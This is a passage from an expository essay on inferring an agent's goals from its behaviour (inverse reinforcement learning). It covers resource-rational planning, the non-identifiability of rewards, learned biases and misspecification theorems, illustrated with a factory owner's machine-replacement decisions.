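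Rawat and Rust compare such predictions to "crash testing" a policy on a computer before anyone adopts it. The owner who plans two periods ahead shows how such a test can mislead. With the familiar machine, a running cost of 4 and a replacement cost of 7, this owner replaces a worn machine at once, as an optimal owner with $\gamma=0.9$ would, so an observer could watch for decades without seeing a mistake.

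Then a manufacturer starts selling the sturdier machine, which wears out in only one period in ten, for 12. Buying it whenever the old one is worn would reduce the owner's cost to 20.9. But 12 is more than the 7.6 it would cost to run the worn machine for two more periods, so the owner keeps the worn machine forever and pays 40. The observer, who had every reason to treat the owner as optimal, wrongly predicts that the owner will buy the sturdier machine. Friedman's billiards player has a similar problem on a slightly sloping table, at least until practice has corrected his aim.

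### The cost of thinking

Planning takes time and effort, so planning less than perfectly may be sensible. Resource-rational models assume that people maximise their reward minus a penalty for the thinking they do. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal chances. Without further thought, A is the better choice because B is worth 9 on average. Working out B's value would change the choice half the time and gain 4 when it did, so it is worth 2 on average. A person whose penalty for working it out is more than 2 should choose A without checking, even though B will sometimes turn out to be better.

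When there are many things to think about, deciding what to consider next is itself a problem of the kind Bellman studied. The state $b$ is what the person has worked out so far. Let $U(b)$ be the expected reward from acting on it immediately, and $\lambda$ the cost of one more step of thought. The value of being in state $b$ is then

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{U(b),\;-\lambda+\max_k E\big[V(b')\mid b,k\big]\Big\}$$

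where $k$ is the next thing to think about and $b'$ what the person will know afterwards.

Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested a model of this type in 2022. Their subjects planned a route through a set of locations and had to click on a location to see what it was worth, so the clicks recorded what each person had considered and in what order. The best order depends on the environment. Following the most promising route first, for instance, is nearly optimal in some environments and wasteful in others. People changed their strategies accordingly, and the resource-rational model described their behaviour better overall than any single rule of thumb. Their choices still differed systematically from the model's predictions, and Callaway and colleagues suggest these differences may reflect further mental limits that the model leaves out.

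Critics see a danger in those further limits. If researchers can freely choose the penalty for each thought, they can make any behaviour optimal by assigning no penalty to the thoughts a person had and a prohibitive one to all others. The owner who looks two periods ahead becomes perfectly rational if the penalty for considering a third is large enough. Penalties chosen this way explain as little as a reward of zero everywhere. Choosing the best thoughts by solving the equation above is also usually harder than making the original decision, which creates a regress. People could at most behave as if they solved it, which brings back Friedman's argument and the need for some process that corrects mistakes.

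The theory becomes testable when the cost of thinking has to be the same in different tasks. Someone who chooses A without checking B must have a thinking cost of at least 2. If the same person makes an equally difficult check that can gain only 1.5 on average, no single cost explains both choices. Experiments that record clicks also limit the researcher's freedom, because a model has to predict what people look at as well as what they choose.

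## Separating goals from errors when neither is known

Outside tennis and the laboratory, the observer rarely knows the goal. Suppose the observer sees the factory owner run a worn machine year after year. Running it costs 4 per period and a replacement costs 8, so an owner who minimised these costs at $\gamma=0.9$ would replace the machine.

The owner may be short-sighted, with a discount factor below 2/3. Or the owner may have $\gamma=0.9$ and plan perfectly, but know of a cost the observer has overlooked, such as lost output during installation, that brings the full cost of a replacement above 10.55. Or the owner may want low costs but have the comparison backwards and pick the most expensive plan, which is to run the worn machine forever at a cost of 40.

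An adviser would need to know which explanation is true. If the owner has the comparison backwards, persuading them to replace worn machines saves 9.66. If a replacement really costs 12, following the same advice loses 5.52. But all three owners run the worn machine in every period, so the adviser cannot tell from any record of this policy, however long, which owner they are advising.

### Every goal fits every policy

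In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the general problem. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a behavioural model that maps reward functions to policies. Here the observer has to infer both. To set aside practical difficulties, they assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

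Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. The possible rewards even include some under which the agent is doing the worst thing it could, whereas reward shaping never changes which policy is best in the agent's own environment.

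An assistant that wants to act for the agent has then gained nothing by watching it. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1, and nothing indicates which is which. Pressing the wrong button loses 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to any environment. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

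### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists normally prefer simpler explanations when several fit the data, and a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

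| Planner | Reward | How well the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for every reward | Zero everywhere | Perfectly, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | As badly as possible |

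The second explanation is that the factory owner loves running worn machines, and the third is that the owner hates it but does it by mistake every time.

If a planner and a reward together explain a policy, then running the planner on the reward is a program for that policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length.

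Even for a complicated policy, the indifferent planner is not much longer than the sensible explanation, because whatever shortens the sensible explanation can be used in the planner too. With twenty machines and one repair crew, a list of the owner's actions has more than a million entries, while "minimise these costs" takes a few lines. The planner need not store the list. Its program can solve Bellman's equation for the same costs, return the resulting policy, and ignore whatever reward it receives.

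Simplicity cannot even settle whether the agent wants something or its opposite. For any planner $p$, define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The owner who wants low costs and mistakenly maximises them has a twin who wants high costs and plans perfectly.

### What is proved and what is argued

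It can be proved without conditions that all these explanations fit the policy, but whether they are among the simplest depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which their constructions add at most $c$ bits to a program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the assumption is modest for ordinary languages, because the constructions need little more than a loop over the actions and a minus sign.

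The size of $c$ still matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit. A difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more likely than another. Absurd explanations can therefore be close to the minimum complexity without being the most probable.

For that, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further conjecture, which is that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the policy itself. They argue that such an explanation must specify the size of every bias in every situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants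 changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the behaviour does not settle such questions, an explanation that does contains extra information. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple procedure without finding one.

The argument from disagreement is the most convincing, but it applies more to people than to simple agents. For a thermostat or a small chess program, the sensible explanation may well be as short as the policy, and the choice between explanations would then depend on a few bits.

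Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours the reward of zero, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

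### Watching the agent elsewhere

The observer of the Pittsburgh-style road map learned a great deal about drivers' rewards from a second environment, because the observer knew how the drivers planned. When the planner is unknown, new environments rule out some explanations but can never rule out others.

An owner with $\gamma=0.6$ replaces a worn machine at any price up to 7.43, and so does an owner with $\gamma=0.9$ and a hidden installation cost of 3.12. The observer cannot tell them apart by varying the price of a new machine, but can by raising the running cost to 8, because the first owner will then pay up to 14.86 and the second up to 17.97. An owner who has the comparison backwards is easier to recognise, because this owner starts replacing machines when the price rises above 10.55.

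But the twin who wants high costs and plans perfectly would also start replacing them at that price, and would match the confused owner in every other experiment. More generally, the observer can treat all the environments as one large environment whose state includes which one the agent is in. The agent then has a single policy for all of them, and the theorem applies to that policy.

### Assumptions about what counts as an error

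People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they cannot have learned from behaviour alone. One such assumption, that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want, is enough to rule out the confused factory owner.

Suppose an advertisement leads someone to buy a product. An observer who assumes that buyers always choose rationally will infer that the person likes the product, but an observer who regards the advertisement as manipulative will not.

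Looking inside the agent may also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but an observer with a record of her reasoning could tell whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. The observer would first have to know which part of the record represents her estimate of her chance of winning, and that takes another assumption.

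Partial knowledge of the goal is often easier to get. Suppose the owner has a second factory, where an auditor has confirmed that no costs are missing. With a running cost of 4, the owner replaces worn machines there at prices up to 7.43, so they plan as if $\gamma$ were 0.6. At the first factory, where there may be hidden costs, they replace machines only at prices up to 5. If they plan the same way in both places, the hidden cost is 2.43. An observer who had assumed $\gamma=0.9$ would have estimated it at 5.55.

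### Learning the errors from known goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in simulations. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. But no one has a complete list of such biases, so the researchers tried to learn the planner from data.

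Their simulated agents moved around small maps with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways, and half of the twelve agents also chose their actions partly at random. A neural network modelled the planner. In one method, the network learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The other method, which used no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

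Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. Averaged over all twelve agents, the score was 89.5% for the method with known rewards and 86.4% for the method without known rewards. The same kind of network scored 79.7% under an assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% under an assumption of optimality.

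The results for the optimal agent also show what happens without any assumption about how well the agent plans.

| Method | Maximum reward earned | Actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts out near-optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

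The last method predicted the agent's actions best, even on maps with new walls, but the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. The errors in a planner and a reward can cancel out, and when they do, accurate predictions are no evidence that the reward is right.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the gap between the exact planner and the networks outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the agents without noise, including most of the biased ones. But over all twelve agents, the exact planner scored only 71.9%, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. The more serious limitation is the assumption that an agent plans the same way across tasks. This was true of these agents by design, but people may well use different rules of thumb for driving and for saving.

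### What a known error reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that an agent that errs can be easier to learn from than an optimal one, if the observer knows exactly how it errs. They represent biases as changes to Bellman's equation. An optimist, for instance, gives good outcomes too much probability, and a short-sighted agent applies the equation for only a few steps.

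Suppose a replacement costs 8 and the observer knows that the running cost is either 4 or 6. An optimal owner with $\gamma=0.9$ replaces the worn machine in both cases, so the observer learns nothing. An owner who looks only two periods ahead replaces it only if 8 is at most 1.9 times the running cost. This owner runs the machine if the cost is 4 and replaces it if the cost is 6, so the observer can identify the cost from a single decision. Which owner's choice is more informative depends on the possible costs. If the running cost were either 2 or 4, the short-sighted owner would run the machine in both cases, and only the optimal owner's choice would be informative.

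Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems, optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward, while an irrational agent's policy identifies it completely. They prove the same for Boltzmann-rational agents. Rust's inference from the frequency of engine replacements relied on a similar effect.

In simulations with small random problems, when each bias was set to its most informative strength, every bias tested except one modelled on loss aversion made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did. Choosing the strength this way favours the biases, so the result does not mean that biases of typical strength help. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on the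 reward, which gave the observer about as much information as narrowing the four candidates to two.

Inferring goals this way requires the right model of the error. Suppose the short-sighted owner has a running cost of 4 and no hidden costs, and runs the worn machine for ten periods. The observer initially thinks a hidden replacement cost of 4 is as likely as none, and wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Under that model, an owner without hidden costs runs the machine 28% of the time, and one with the hidden cost runs it 81% of the time. After ten periods, the observer puts the odds in favour of the hidden cost at about 48,000 to 1, which is further from the truth than the even odds it started with.

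Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that assuming Boltzmann rationality for a biased agent often gave worse results than keeping the initial probabilities. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually did better, but this is not guaranteed. An observer who knew that the owner was short-sighted, but thought the owner looked three periods ahead instead of two, would again infer a hidden cost that does not exist.

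### Which mistakes are harmless

In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust say that economics and machine learning still share the basic assumption that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. If that assumption is never exactly true, the observer needs to know how much error it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate's 2025 theorems about hyperbolic discounters are for an observer with the right behavioural model, but they had earlier studied observers with the wrong one.

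Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let $f$ be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the agent follows. An agent with the true reward $R^*$ produces the policy $g(R^*)$, and the observer looks for a reward $R_H$ that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

$$f(R_H)=g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to the error if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever the true reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and that $f$ would lead to an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct.

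Under this definition, an error is harmless exactly when the agent behaves as the assumed model predicts for some other, equivalent reward. For example, if the noise scale $\sigma$ is 2 but the observer assumes it is 1, every inferred reward is half its true value, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

| Assumed model | Harmless for the optimal policies | Harmless for the full ranking |
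|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | No error | No error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong noise scale only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong noise scale, and others with no simple description | Wrong noise scale only |

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can identify the better action even when that assumption is wrong. Suppose an owner makes the better choice 90% of the time, whatever is at stake. At the original prices, replacing a worn machine is better by 0.97. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\sigma=1$ infers an advantage of $\ln 9$, or 2.2, which is too large but still favours replacement. The optimality model does not allow for mistakes. If the agent's policy is not optimal for its true reward, the model treats that policy as either impossible or optimal for a different reward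 that favours other actions.

A wrong noise scale is harmless only if all the rewards can be rescaled together. In the factory example, the owner replaces 80% of worn machines, and a replacement is known to cost 8. The observer inferred a running cost of 4.56 from that frequency with $\sigma=1$ but would infer 6.08 with $\sigma=2$, so estimating the cost in dollars requires the correct noise scale.

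### How a small mistake becomes a large one

No common behavioural model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that such an error can change the inferred optimal policies, but presumed that a slight error would have only a slight effect. The later work proves that even a slight error can have a large effect. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 means that they are opposites, an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

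The factory owner's case, in its simple form, does not show this. An observer who sees the owner replace worn machines at a price of 8 infers a running cost of at least 3.03 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and at least 3.07 if $\gamma$ is 0.89.

Now suppose the supplier requires a deposit. Whenever the owner will start the next period with a good machine, they pay 900 today and get 1,000 back then. At $\gamma=0.9$ the refund is worth 900 today, so the deposit does not affect the owner's decisions. An observer who knows about the deposit but assumes $\gamma=0.89$ values the refund at 890. To this observer, replacing a machine appears to cost 18 instead of 8, and keeping a good one appears to cost 5 per period. Because the owner still replaces worn machines, the observer infers a running cost of at least 10, although the true figure is 4. A larger deposit would increase the error.

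The deposit is a form of reward shaping, which cancels only at the right discount factor. Insurance likewise cancels only at the right transition probabilities. If the owner pays 500 each period to insure a good machine and receives 1,000 when it wears out, the contract is fair at the true probability of 0.5. An observer who believes the probability is 0.49 thinks the owner loses 10 a period on the contract, and infers a running cost of at least 9.2.

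These are worst cases, and an observer who can rule out large payments that cancel has much less to worry about. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm. But the restriction has to be true of the agent, and real firms do have deposits, loans and insurance, which involve payments that cancel. The observer also cannot use the same behaviour to check the restriction.

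Skalse and Abate also prove that in any model where small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, two nearly identical policies can come from opposite rewards. An owner for whom replacing is better by 0.01 replaces a worn machine 50.25% of the time at $\sigma=1$. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the observer infers the opposite preference. This result is less worrying than the one about discount factors, because it concerns agents who are almost indifferent. If the observer advised this owner to keep a worn machine for another period, the owner would lose 0.01 by doing so.
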